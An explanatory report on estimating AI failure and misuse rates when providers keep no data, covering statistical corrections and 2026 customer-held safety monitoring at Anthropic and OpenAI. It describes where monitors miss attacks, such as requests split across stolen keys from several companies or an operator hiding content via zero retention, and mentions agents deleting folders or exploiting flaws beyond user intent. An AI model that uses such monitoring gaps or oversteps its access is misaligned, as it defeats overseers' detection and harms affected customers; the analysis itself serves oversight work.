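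The biggest difference between drug and AI incident reporting may be the doctor, who is trained to recognize side effects, sees many patients and usually has no stake in the drug. *Educational Interventions Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, the American Academy of Family Physicians' summary of a 2024 research review, suggests that training can also improve reporting. Nobody plays the doctor's role for AI. In cases of misuse, the person who knows most about the harm is the one who intended it. The programmer whose agent deleted the folder sees only her own sessions, and may have to explain to her manager why she gave it permission.

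In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting system for AI modeled on those for drugs, vehicles, aviation and cybersecurity. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users and the companies that deploy AI could report less serious harm voluntarily. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so the FDA would receive reports of failures in AI medical devices. Regulators would review the list of reportable events regularly and expand it if necessary.

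To address people's reluctance to report, Gailmard and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that report promptly and honestly, and confidential channels for those that fear embarrassment. They model the proposal on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the US aviation regulator. That system offers pilots some protection from penalties, including license suspension. A bank might be more willing to describe its deleted folder under similar terms, particularly if it could leave out its code and customers' names.

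Starting with severe events is sensible because it avoids burying regulators in trivial reports, but it makes statistical comparison harder. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares one kind of report with all the others, so it needs plenty of ordinary complaints as a background, and a database of only severe events would lack them. Voluntary reports could supply that background, but which models and failures they covered would depend on who chose to report.

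Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reports can't show the size of a risk without data on how much people use each model. Providers could supply some of that data from their billing records, even for ZDR customers. Mengesha and colleagues would decline to answer when the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100. They rank direct measurements from an authoritative source as the strongest evidence and give drug-safety registries as an example. That ranking seems too high for a registry of spontaneous reports, because many reactions are never reported.

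If only developers had to report incidents, the reports would also omit any that are missing from their records. A developer may never hear about a deletion at a bank that uses ZDR, and under this proposal the bank could choose not to report it.

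## Statistical corrections and their limits

A provider can sometimes estimate how often its model failed in conversations it never stored. Statisticians have several methods for this, developed mostly for surveys and for counting populations that are hard to observe. Besides the stored records, every method needs either an assumption about the missing conversations or some new data.

On the invented platform from earlier, the provider sees 80 million of its 100 million conversations and finds 1 failure per 10,000. It doesn't know that the rate in the conversations it can't see is 5 per 10,000, which brings the true overall rate to 1.8 per 10,000.

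### Weighting

Weighting lets each stored conversation stand in for similar conversations the provider didn't store. If the provider stores a quarter of a group's conversations, each stored one counts four times. The provider's usage records give the size of each group. The table shows a different invented platform with two groups.

| Group | All conversations | Stored | Weight | Failures per 10,000 stored |
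|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 60 million | 57 million | 1.05 | 1 |
| Businesses | 40 million | 10 million | 4 | 4 |

The stored conversations have a failure rate of about 1.45 per 10,000. Weighting raises the rate to 2.2 because it increases businesses' share of the total from 15% to 40%.

Analysts can use much finer groups. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a survey of researchers, had data on the field, publication record, citations, academic age and earlier AI use of everyone contacted. Within each field, it used the other characteristics to estimate each person's chance of responding, then reweighted the respondents to resemble everyone contacted. This removes the bias only if the data are missing at random.

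Analysts can rarely check that assumption. *Selection in Surveys*, by Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, tests it by linking a survey about work to administrative records for the whole population. Participants had very different outcomes from nonparticipants, and the differences persisted after the researchers corrected for observable characteristics.

Weighting fails when a group has no stored conversations. Suppose 5 million of the 40 million business conversations come from banks, all under zero data retention (ZDR). A bank's conversation has no chance of being stored, so its weight would be one divided by zero. The analyst can avoid this by grouping banks with other businesses, and the calculation then gives 2.2 as before. But if the banks' agents fail in 20 of every 10,000 conversations, the true rate is 3.0, and the analyst could not detect the error from the weighted data.

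The failure rates that Williams and colleagues measured at OpenAI come from ChatGPT conversations, and reweighting those conversations cannot make up for the missing sessions with the coding agent Codex. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data*, which has the same gap, "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". An outsider could give extra weight to the work-related messages in that data, but this would assume that employees have the same problems with personal ChatGPT accounts as companies have with coding agents, which seems unlikely.

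Storing a small share of the banks' conversations wouldn't help much either. If the provider had 50,000 of their 5 million conversations, each would have a weight of 100, and they might all come from two or three small, atypical banks.

### Selection models

Analysts can use selection models, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, to try to estimate how people who withhold data differ in ways the analysts can't observe. They need a factor that affects whether people share their data but has no other connection with the outcome.

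Suppose a provider offers a discount for sharing data to a randomly chosen half of its customers. Without the offer, 40% of customers share, and the model fails them in 2 of every 10,000 conversations. With the offer, 60% share, and the rate among them is 3. Chance decided who got the offer, so the two halves should otherwise be alike, and the difference must come from the extra 20% of customers whom the discount persuaded. If all customers use the model equally, the failure rate for those customers is

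(60 × 3 − 40 × 2) / 20 = 5 per 10,000

The provider now knows that customers who shared data only because of the discount have more failures, so the 40% who refused even with the discount may have more still. The data can't show how many more, because two different assumptions fit them perfectly. If the failure rate keeps rising in a straight line as customers become less willing to share, the refusers' rate is 8 and the overall rate is 5. If it levels off, the refusers' rate is 5 and the overall rate is 3.8.

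Heckman's model writes the same idea as two equations:

a customer shares if a + bX + cZ + u > 0

a failure occurs if d + eX + v > 0

X stands for the characteristics the analyst can see, and Z for the discount, which appears only in the first equation. The terms u and v stand for everything the analyst can't see. If they are uncorrelated, the data are missing at random and weighting would have been enough. A negative correlation means customers who are more willing to share have fewer failures. The analyst estimates the correlation from how the observed failure rate changes when Z changes the share of customers who take part. The original model also assumes that u and v are jointly normal, which determines the shape of the curve beyond the observed customers.

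*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) applied such models to HIV tests in a rural part of South Africa. In 2010, 45% of the women contacted agreed to a test, and 27% of those tested were positive. Late that year, interviewers began giving households a 50-rand food voucher, which people could keep even if they refused the test. More people then agreed to a test, and a larger share of those tested were positive, which suggests that the women who normally refused were more likely to have HIV.

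Filling in the missing results from characteristics such as age, education and place of residence gave an estimate of 28%, close to the raw figure. The preferred selection model gave 37%, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 41%. It used both the voucher and the interviewer's identity, since some interviewers are more persuasive than others. With the voucher alone, the estimate was 33% or 39%, depending on the assumed distribution. For men, the results were too uncertain to show whether refusals had caused any bias.

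McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that the vouchers weren't assigned at random. Managers introduced them because participation was low, and nearly everyone who received one lived in a household that interviewers contacted in October or November. Two different factors gave similar results, which makes the estimate more believable but doesn't prove it.

AI companies sometimes change their privacy defaults. On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training its models on the prompts, outputs and code snippets of people with individual plans for Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. A new default probably has a large effect on who shares data, so it meets half of the requirement.

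GitHub changed the data-sharing default for all the individual Copilot plans on the same day, so a rise in failures among sharers that month could mean either that the new sharers had more failures or that GitHub had released a worse model. The business plans didn't change and could serve as a comparison, but only if GitHub had another way to measure failures there. Some users may also have stopped giving Copilot sensitive code once they knew about the training, which would change the work and possibly the failures. GitHub kept earlier opt-outs in force, so the change provides no information about people who had already refused.

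Anthropic's change was more gradual. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users from August 28 to October 8 to decide whether to allow training, after which they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. People therefore switched on different days, which looks more like an experiment than a single switch for everyone does, but they picked the days themselves, and heavy users probably saw the notice first.

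A change of default would qualify if the provider first introduced it for randomly chosen accounts. But the company would then be selecting at random whose data it collected without their active choice, which many users would reasonably dislike. Randomizing a payment or the wording of a neutral question would raise fewer objections.

Statistical corrections can fail even when they use data from a randomized experiment. Dutz and colleagues randomized payments for taking part in their survey, but the existing corrections they tried gave results that were either very wide or far from the truth. A standard selection model places everyone on a single scale from willing to unwilling, but payments and reminder emails had changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. When Dutz and colleagues allowed for two kinds of reluctance, the results were narrower and closer to the truth. A discount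 for sharing telemetry and a new default setting might likewise attract quite different customers.

Banks present a more basic difficulty because the experiment may produce no data from them. Neither GitHub's change nor Anthropic's covered business contracts, and banks' lawyers might refuse to share data at any discount a provider could offer. The model could then only extrapolate from customers who were easier to persuade.

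### Bounds

The economist Charles Manski has long argued that researchers should report a range when they can't justify a single number. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that the assumption that data are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. He starts instead by assuming nothing about the missing cases.

On the invented platform, the error formula from earlier gives

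true rate = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × unseen rate

with both rates per 10,000. The unseen rate could be anything from zero to 10,000, since the model might never fail in those conversations or might fail in all of them. The true rate is therefore between 0.8 and 2,000.8 per 10,000, or between 0.008% and about 20%. The width of this range equals the missing share, so it stays the same however many conversations the provider stores. It is correct but useless, because nobody needed a calculation to rule out a failure rate of 30%.

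The range narrows quickly if the provider can defend a limit on how bad the unseen conversations are.

| Highest plausible unseen rate, relative to the seen rate | Range for the true rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Twice | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 5 times | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| 10 times | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 50 times | 0.8 to 10.8 |
| No limit | 0.8 to 2,000.8 |

A limit of ten times gives a usable range that contains the true rate of 1.8, while a limit of twice would give a range that excludes it. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

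Sometimes an analyst knows only the direction of the difference between people in the data and people missing from it. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, studied Illinois, New York and Italy in April 2020, when each had tested less than 2% of its population. Without any assumption about untested people, the data were consistent with almost any infection rate. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person. They also allowed for some infected people testing negative. Under these assumptions, the infection rate in Italy was between 0.3% and 51%.

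That range is still enormous, but the bounds showed that the death rate among everyone infected in Italy was at most 8.6%. This ruled out a figure people were using, the death rate of about 12.5% among confirmed cases. AI providers can't make the same assumption about direction as easily, because ZDR customers may have more or fewer failures than other customers.

Bounds can also be used in reverse, to calculate how high the unseen rate would have to be for the whole platform to reach a given threshold. If a regulator would act at 2 incidents per 10,000, the unseen rate would have to be at least 6 per 10,000 for the platform to reach that level. The provider and the regulator can then argue about whether the model could plausibly fail six times as often for ZDR customers, which is an easier question to answer than what the true rate is.

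Manski also suggests ways to make a decision without settling on one number. One is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, the gap between what an option costs and what the best choice would have cost. In an invented example, each failure costs $100 and a safeguard that prevents all of them costs $1.5 million. The platform's failures cost $1 million at the observed rate of 1 per 10,000, which is less than the safeguard, but they cost between $0.8 million and $2.8 million if the true rate is between 0.8 and 2.8 per 10,000. A provider that buys the safeguard overspends by at most $0.7 million, while one that doesn't could lose $1.3 million more than it had to, so by this rule the provider should buy it.

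*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds to public incident databases, with a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. A provider can work out the share missing from its telemetry using billing records, but nobody knows what share of incidents a public database lacks. If that share is close to 94%, the median across studies of unreported drug reactions, the bounds will be very wide.

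### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and checking how many of a second catch have marks. The same method can use the overlap between two lists of AI incidents to estimate how many incidents are on neither list. Like the proportional reporting ratio used in drug safety monitoring, it doesn't require a count of users.

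Suppose one list contains 60 incidents and another contains 40, and 12 incidents are on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 60, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of 200:

total = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither.

The calculation can work even if one list has very uneven coverage. In the table, half of the 200 incidents happened to consumers and half at banks. List A includes 50% of the consumer incidents but only 10% of the bank incidents, while list B includes 20% of each.

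| | Consumers | Banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| On list A | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| On list B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| On both | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The estimate is still 200, even though list A is a poor sample of incidents, because list B includes a fifth of the incidents on list A and a fifth of the rest.

If confidentiality keeps bank incidents off both lists, the estimate is too low. Suppose list B still has 40 entries but catches 30% of the consumer incidents and 10% of the bank ones. The overlap is then 15 consumer incidents and one bank incident, and the estimate falls to 60 × 40 / 16 = 150. If the 60 and 40 entries all come from the 100 consumer incidents, the expected overlap is 24 and the estimate is 100, which is the correct number of consumer incidents but leaves out every bank incident. An analyst might find this result reassuring, because a larger overlap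 normally suggests that the lists are more complete.

Public lists of AI incidents have many of the same gaps. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on media coverage. Kumar and colleagues warn that the counts in their registry of agent incidents depend on who publishes, and that a single research website is its largest source. If a bank does not disclose that its folder was deleted, the incident will be missing from all of these lists because they all depend on published reports.

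Analysts also have to recognize when two entries describe the same event. Differing definitions make this harder, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the OECD's monitor can split one event into several entries because it groups news articles within a four-day window. If an analyst failed to match four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. This error is in the opposite direction from the effect of confidentiality, but the two may not cancel out.

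A more useful second list would come from a source that omits incidents for different reasons. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from their policyholders. A bank might tell its insurer about a costly failure that it would never describe to a journalist. An insurer's list would still leave out uninsured companies and losses too small to claim for.

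With three or more lists, analysts can allow for some kinds of overlap between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents no system recorded and how many people died in them. But extra lists don't help with incidents that could never appear on any list.

### Counting an agent's unlogged actions

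One careful study has tested the method on AI agents. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) asked whether an auditor could use several incomplete logs to count the actions missing from all of them. He published the study on November 16 and revised it on November 30. All the data were synthetic. The agents worked through made-up tickets in test environments, where a separate ledger kept the true count of their actions.

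In the main experiment, the test system replayed 316 to 353 actions from recorded agent sessions in each run. Three logs tracked the actions. One came from the program running the agent and another from the system receiving the agent's requests, and both passed through relays that could fail. The third recorded only the final state of the environment and any messages the agent had sent, so it missed anything the agent later overwrote or undid. During each run, Theodoro shut down both relays for 15 to 45 seconds, and the logs lost whatever they would normally lose in such an outage. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from all three logs.

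He then treated the first two logs as one list and the final state as the other. The 95% margin of error contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the estimate was typically off by about four actions. Counting every action that appeared in any log typically missed 22 actions.

Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 for technical faults, such as calls made too late. According to the power log of the laptop that ran the experiment, most of the exclusions happened near a time when it was asleep or on battery. The remaining 277 runs met the standard he had set in advance, which was 90% coverage even after allowing for chance. If the excluded runs count as failures, the method succeeded in 269 of 300, which is not enough to show that it meets the standard.

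Without the final-state log, the true count fell within the margin of error in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was about 54 actions too low on average. The same outage had removed actions from both of the other logs, so their remaining records overlapped heavily. Confidentiality has a similar effect on two public incident databases, because it keeps the same incidents out of both.

Theodoro also ran four studies in which he removed records from complete logs by simulation. From all five, he derived six conditions for trusting the estimate:

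1. No trusted counter already numbers every action. If one does, an auditor should just read it.
2. The auditor can match records of the same action exactly. When Theodoro matched them by what the action did, the margin of error contained the truth 89% of the time in one environment and 40% in another.
3. At least two logs list every action individually, whatever route it takes, and they don't lose a whole batch at once. When an agent ran many actions through a script that the logs recorded as one action, coverage was 76%.
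4. One of the logs is of a different kind from the others, like the record of the final state.
5. Actions that the other logs lose together are as visible in that log as the rest. When the simulation lost 20% more of the actions that the final state couldn't show, coverage fell to 19%.
6. The margin of error allows for losses that come in blocks. An ordinary one had 56% coverage when 12 consecutive actions disappeared together.

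Nothing in the estimates showed when they had failed, so an auditor has to check these conditions by studying how the logs work. The main experiment also used only one test system, and many of its runs shared the same recorded sessions.

This approach could be quite useful inside a bank that keeps its own logs. A nightly comparison of the bank's files could serve as the record of the final state, and would show a deleted folder even if the agent's log had lost the command that deleted it. The approach is much less useful to a provider trying to estimate failures at customers who have opted out. Theodoro studied accidental losses, but an opt-out removes every record of a customer's conversations from the provider's logs, and the same customer may have good reasons to keep its failures off any other list.

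### Follow-up sampling

The most direct solution is to examine some of the missing conversations. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed that interviewers visit a random sample of the people who ignore mailed questionnaires. The analyst then uses those answers to represent everyone who didn't reply. The sample can be small because it only has to represent that group.

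On the invented platform, an auditor would examine a random sample of the 20 million unseen conversations. At a failure rate of 5 per 10,000, a sample of 50,000 should contain about 25 failures. The typical error in a count of rare events is about its square root, here 5, so the estimated rate would typically be off by 20%. The provider would then calculate

true rate = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per 10,000

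with a typical error of about 0.2, or 11%, compared with 44% for the stored conversations alone.

| Unseen conversations audited | Expected failures | Typical error in the unseen rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 25 | 20% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,250,000 | 625 | 4% |

Random sampling is a poor way to study very rare failures. If a failure occurs in 5 of every million conversations, an auditor would need to sample about 5 million conversations to find 25 cases.

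The figure of 20% also assumes that the conversations are independent. But an auditor would probably get permission from a limited number of customers and look at many conversations from each. Failures at one bank tend to resemble each other because its agents all use the same systems. If the 50,000 conversations came from 50 customers, even a correlation of 0.001 between conversations at the same customer would roughly double the variance, raising the typical error to 28%.

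Reading 50,000 conversations at two minutes each would take one person about 42 working weeks. An auditor can save time by reading every conversation that a classifier flags and a random sample of the rest. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a commercial system for checking the quality of online content, uses this approach to estimate how many bad items its automatic filter lets through. Each audited item gets a weight of one divided by its chance of being audited.

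Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 agent sessions. Reviewers read all the flagged sessions and find 30 failures. They also read one in 50 of the other 99,000 sessions and find one failure, which is weighted to count as 50. The estimate is 80 failures, or 8 per 10,000 sessions. Without the weights, the 31 failures in 2,980 sessions would give a rate 13 times too high. But the weighted estimate depends heavily on a single case. It would have been 30 if reviewers had found no failures among the unflagged sessions, and 130 if they had found two. *PinSieve* limits extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

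Under ZDR, the provider has no old conversations to sample. The bank could open its own logs to an auditor, or it could agree in advance to let the provider keep a random one in 400 conversations, which would yield 50,000 from the platform's 20 million. Software could also audit the records where the bank keeps them and return only the totals.

The bank would have to consent, since it is the provider's customer and holds the contract, but its authority may not extend to everyone in the conversations. An agent's session can contain an employee's messages and a client's account details, and bank secrecy or privacy law may limit who can see them. A hospital would have to consider its patients, and a company that builds an app on a provider's API would have to consider what it has promised its users. A customer could reasonably decide that one in 400 is still too many, because a single leaked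 conversation can seriously harm the person it concerns.

Refusals bring the selection bias back. Suppose the auditor asks a random sample of ZDR customers and half of them agree. The model fails in 2 of every 10,000 conversations with customers who agree and 8 of every 10,000 with those who refuse. If both groups use the model equally, the average is still 5, but the auditor finds 2. The provider then estimates the true rate as 1.2, which is closer to the truth than the original 1 but still a third too low.

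*Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* cites evidence that people who know or suspect they have HIV are more likely to decline a test. A bank that knows its agent has deleted customer files has a similar reason to decline an audit. Payment may persuade some customers, but as *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) points out, incentives usually encourage a response without guaranteeing one. Asking for consent when the customer signs the contract, before either side knows of any failures, would help. The provider could also make audits a condition of zero data retention, although some customers would probably switch to a model on their own machines.

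An audit with many refusals is still useful if the provider combines it with bounds. In the example, the provider has rates for 90% of all conversations after the audit, and these contribute 1.0 per 10,000 to the true rate. If the refusers' rate is at most ten times the rate in the stored conversations, the remaining 10% contribute between 0 and 1.0. The true rate is therefore between 1.0 and 2.0, which is half as wide as the range of 0.8 to 2.8 before the audit.

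## Safety monitoring when the provider keeps no data

In customer-held monitoring, automated safety checks run on conversation records that a customer, such as a bank, either stores itself or controls through encryption keys. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced such systems in 2026. The companies designed them mainly to catch attacks, so they send out only safety signals, which are limited alerts that leave out the underlying conversation. Whether these signals also help anyone count failures depends on who receives them.

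### The dispute over 30 days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of prompts and responses for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule affected only organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR) and wanted the new models. Anthropic already stored consumer chats, and businesses could keep ZDR on older models.

Anthropic requires data logs so that it can find attacks that show up only across many requests, such as espionage by governments and data extortion. The company expected customers to dislike the rule. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it called the rule essential but thought it would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

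Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many organizations, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that banks, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy rules such as the GDPR. This overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a company have a supplier store personal data under a suitable contract.

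On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it described as a way to keep offering ZDR on its frontier models. It planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as an option and cited the white paper.

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. It designed EFS with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ordinary ZDR. The 30-day rule still applied to ZDR organizations unless Anthropic had told them they were eligible. EFS entered public beta in late November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

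A bank could therefore have gone from not using Fable in the summer to using it under ZDR in September and under EFS in November. Each step affects the failure data differently. While the bank is not using Fable, no failures are missing from the provider's records, but the provider cannot tell from those records how the model would behave at a bank.

Suppose a new model handles 10 million sessions a month over the summer. The provider stores all of them and correctly measures 2 failures per 10,000. In September, banks add 5 million sessions a month under zero data retention (ZDR), and the model fails in 6 of every 10,000 of those sessions. The provider still measures 2 per 10,000, but the true rate across all sessions is now 3.3. The provider could not have predicted this from its summer data, even though that data was complete.

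### One suspicious pattern in each system

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of a pattern that checking single requests would miss. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A thief with the bank's stolen API key could ask the first question on Monday and the second on Thursday.

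Under Anthropic's June rule, both conversations are still stored on Thursday, either by Anthropic or by the cloud platform the bank uses to access Claude. Automated systems can connect the two conversations and flag them. One of Anthropic's approved reviewers can then read them and decide whether they look like an attack.

To use ZDR with Private Safety Processing, the bank first has to set up storage that it controls. OpenAI's software reads the two conversations there and connects them. The bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only a category and a severity, perhaps "cyberattack, high", which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read the conversations even after an alert. The bank investigates with its own records and can share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or to help with an investigation. For example, if the questions had come from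 the bank's own security testers, it could explain that.

OpenAI's preview also described a version in which OpenAI stores the text but the customer controls the encryption keys. The developer documentation now lists an option called Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", which keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. After written notice, OpenAI can replace a customer's ordinary ZDR with this option for particular models. Private Retention excludes the content from human review "unless required by applicable law". A bank would presumably want to know who could decrypt the logs in that case.

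With EFS, the bank can keep the text in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic and create a "Safety Case" when they find a threat. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a case contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team retrieves the case from storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that collects the bank's other security alerts. The team then looks up the conversations itself. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, Amazon or Google operates the safeguards, and the data stays in that company's environment.

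| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Safety Processing with OpenAI's storage, as previewed | EFS with customer storage and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The bank's infrastructure | OpenAI | The bank's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The company that stores the text, unless an eligible bank adds its own | The bank | The bank | The bank |
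| What reads the text | Automated checks, then approved reviewers if needed | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, or safeguards run by Amazon or Google |
| What the provider's staff see | Flagged conversations | Category and severity | Category and severity | No conversations; Anthropic doesn't mention a signal or count |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The bank | The bank | The bank |

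Customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so two companies "on EFS" may have quite different arrangements. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

### What reaches the provider

According to both Anthropic's announcement and Pogorelec's account of the beta, EFS flags go directly to the customer. Neither mentions any signal or count for Anthropic itself, though a count may still exist. Where Anthropic runs the software that creates the cases, it could easily count them without anybody seeing a conversation, and it already keeps classifier results for ordinary ZDR customers. On Bedrock or Google's service, Amazon or Google would have to pass the total on to Anthropic.

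Whether EFS can improve Anthropic's incident statistics depends on whether the company receives a count of EFS cases. Without that count, an attack that EFS detects at a bank is missing from the statistics unless the bank reports it. Until Anthropic clarifies whether it receives the count, readers of its misuse reports shouldn't assume that the figures include EFS cases.

OpenAI can do better because it receives a category and a severity. It can count signals by month and compare them with the amount of use, which it knows from billing. But the number of signals can be very different from the number of incidents. The hypothetical classifier from earlier flagged 1,090 requests, of which only 90 were misuse. If Private Safety Processing had the same accuracy, OpenAI would see 1,090 signals and wouldn't know which 90 were misuse.

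The customers have the text, so they could find out whether a signal reflects genuine misuse. OpenAI would learn some of their conclusions from appeals, but an innocent customer has much more reason to appeal than a customer whose employee misused the model. Suppose customers contest 60% of the 1,000 false alarms and volunteer information about 10% of the 90 genuine cases. OpenAI then hears about 600 false alarms and nine genuine cases. Genuine misuse makes up 1.5% of the cases it hears about, compared with 8% of all signals, so OpenAI could conclude that its system is much less accurate than it is.

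Customers could send OpenAI a one-word label for each alert, such as "genuine", "mistaken" or "unsure". This would take little effort and give OpenAI a much more accurate count of genuine cases without it reading any customer content. Customers might hesitate to report a genuine case, particularly if they could lose their account as a result.

### Detecting an attack on one customer

Supporters of customer-held monitoring can reasonably expect it to restore much of the detection that ZDR removes, because software that compares requests from different days needs the same text wherever that text is stored. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's preview, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that no system can detect behavior over time unless it keeps some record of past activity. He considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible, because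 security companies have worked with derived indicators for a generation, and expects verification to be the hard part.

Verification is difficult for customers too. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so the argument for these systems is based on how they are supposed to work.

The two new systems should work best when a key is stolen. Under ordinary ZDR, the bank might notice the theft only when its bill goes up. With either new system, its security team gets an alert, sees that the bank's own software didn't send the requests, and cancels the key. The bank has a strong reason to act quickly, and it knows far better than the provider which requests are normal.

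Customer-held monitoring is much less effective when the customer is responsible for the misuse. In the biology case described earlier, a platform operator used a ZDR service to hide content from Anthropic. An EFS alert sent to that operator would mainly have warned them to be more careful. Under OpenAI's system, a series of severe signals could at least lead OpenAI to suspend the account. Checks on single requests would still run in both cases.

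Even an honest customer needs staff to read the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs at regulated firms that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A large bank already has a team for this, but a company with 30 employees that builds an app on Claude may leave the alerts unread for weeks.

The new systems would also miss many ordinary failures. EFS scans for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. A coding agent that deletes the wrong test folder with valid permissions probably wouldn't trigger an alert, but the bank would have the conversation and could work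 out what had happened. The Stack reports that customers store this data under their own retention policies, so a careful bank could keep the record for longer than Anthropic's 30 days.

### Learning from many customers

Monitoring by customers restores much less of what a provider learns by comparing its customers. Suppose the thief has keys from three companies and uses the first to ask about the software weakness, the second to ask about remote access, and the third to ask about security tools. Each company's monitoring records one harmless question. A provider with all three conversations might connect them by their wording. Without the text, it would have to rely on metadata, such as the requests' network address.

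Both companies cite attacks that span several accounts as a reason for their new systems, but neither explains in its announcement whether the software can compare different customers' conversations. This should be feasible for accounts within one bank, but it is much harder across banks because each keeps its text in separate storage under separate keys, partly to prevent outsiders from combining it.

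It is also hard to tell whether accidents are related. If an agent made the same mistake at 40 companies, as in the earlier example, and the monitoring recognized it, OpenAI would receive 40 signals with the same category. That would be a good reason to investigate, but engineers would have to persuade some of the companies to share details before they could tell whether the cases had the same cause. Anthropic might not know that there was a problem to investigate.

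Keeping no data can also weaken the provider's classifiers. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS conversations to train its models or classifiers. That promise is important to customers, but it means a new kind of attack on a bank won't improve the classifier unless the bank chooses to share what happened. If the largest companies all move to customer-held monitoring, attacks on them will be underrepresented in what the provider learns, even though these companies are attractive targets.

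OpenAI's documentation describes one possible exception, called Private Retention, under which OpenAI may keep a sample of requests, along with flagged content, for automated safety review. If the sample is random, software could use it to estimate how often the model fails these customers, much like the follow-up samples in the previous section, without anyone having to read the requests. However, the estimate would depend on the software's judgment and would miss any failure the software doesn't recognize.

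### The case for confidentiality and the critics' reply

Businesses that refused to let Anthropic store their conversations objected to outsiders reading the results of monitoring, but not necessarily to monitoring itself. Many already monitor their own staff for theft and fraud, and Anthropic says they wanted help extending this to AI agents. Strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety, and these companies have reviewers who are trained and cleared to read them.

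A bank that uses a new supplier to store sensitive data also has to tell all its customers, change contracts, and check how the supplier protects the data. Keeping each bank's conversations in its own account also limits the damage from a break-in, because a thief who broke into a provider's central store could get every client's conversations.

Customer-held storage also changes who a court can order to hand over the records. The order in the New York Times case covered logs that OpenAI held, so a similar order probably wouldn't cover text that only a bank holds. But the bank's opponents in a lawsuit could demand that text. Ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't create this record at the provider or require the bank to create one, so customer-held monitoring is less private in this respect than the arrangement it replaces.

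A more basic objection from critics is that software able to scan a conversation can read it. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, calls EFS "closer to zero data custody" than to zero data retention, because Anthropic keeps "a standing read permission". MindStudio is right at least about the permission, since the monitoring would stop if the bank withdrew it.

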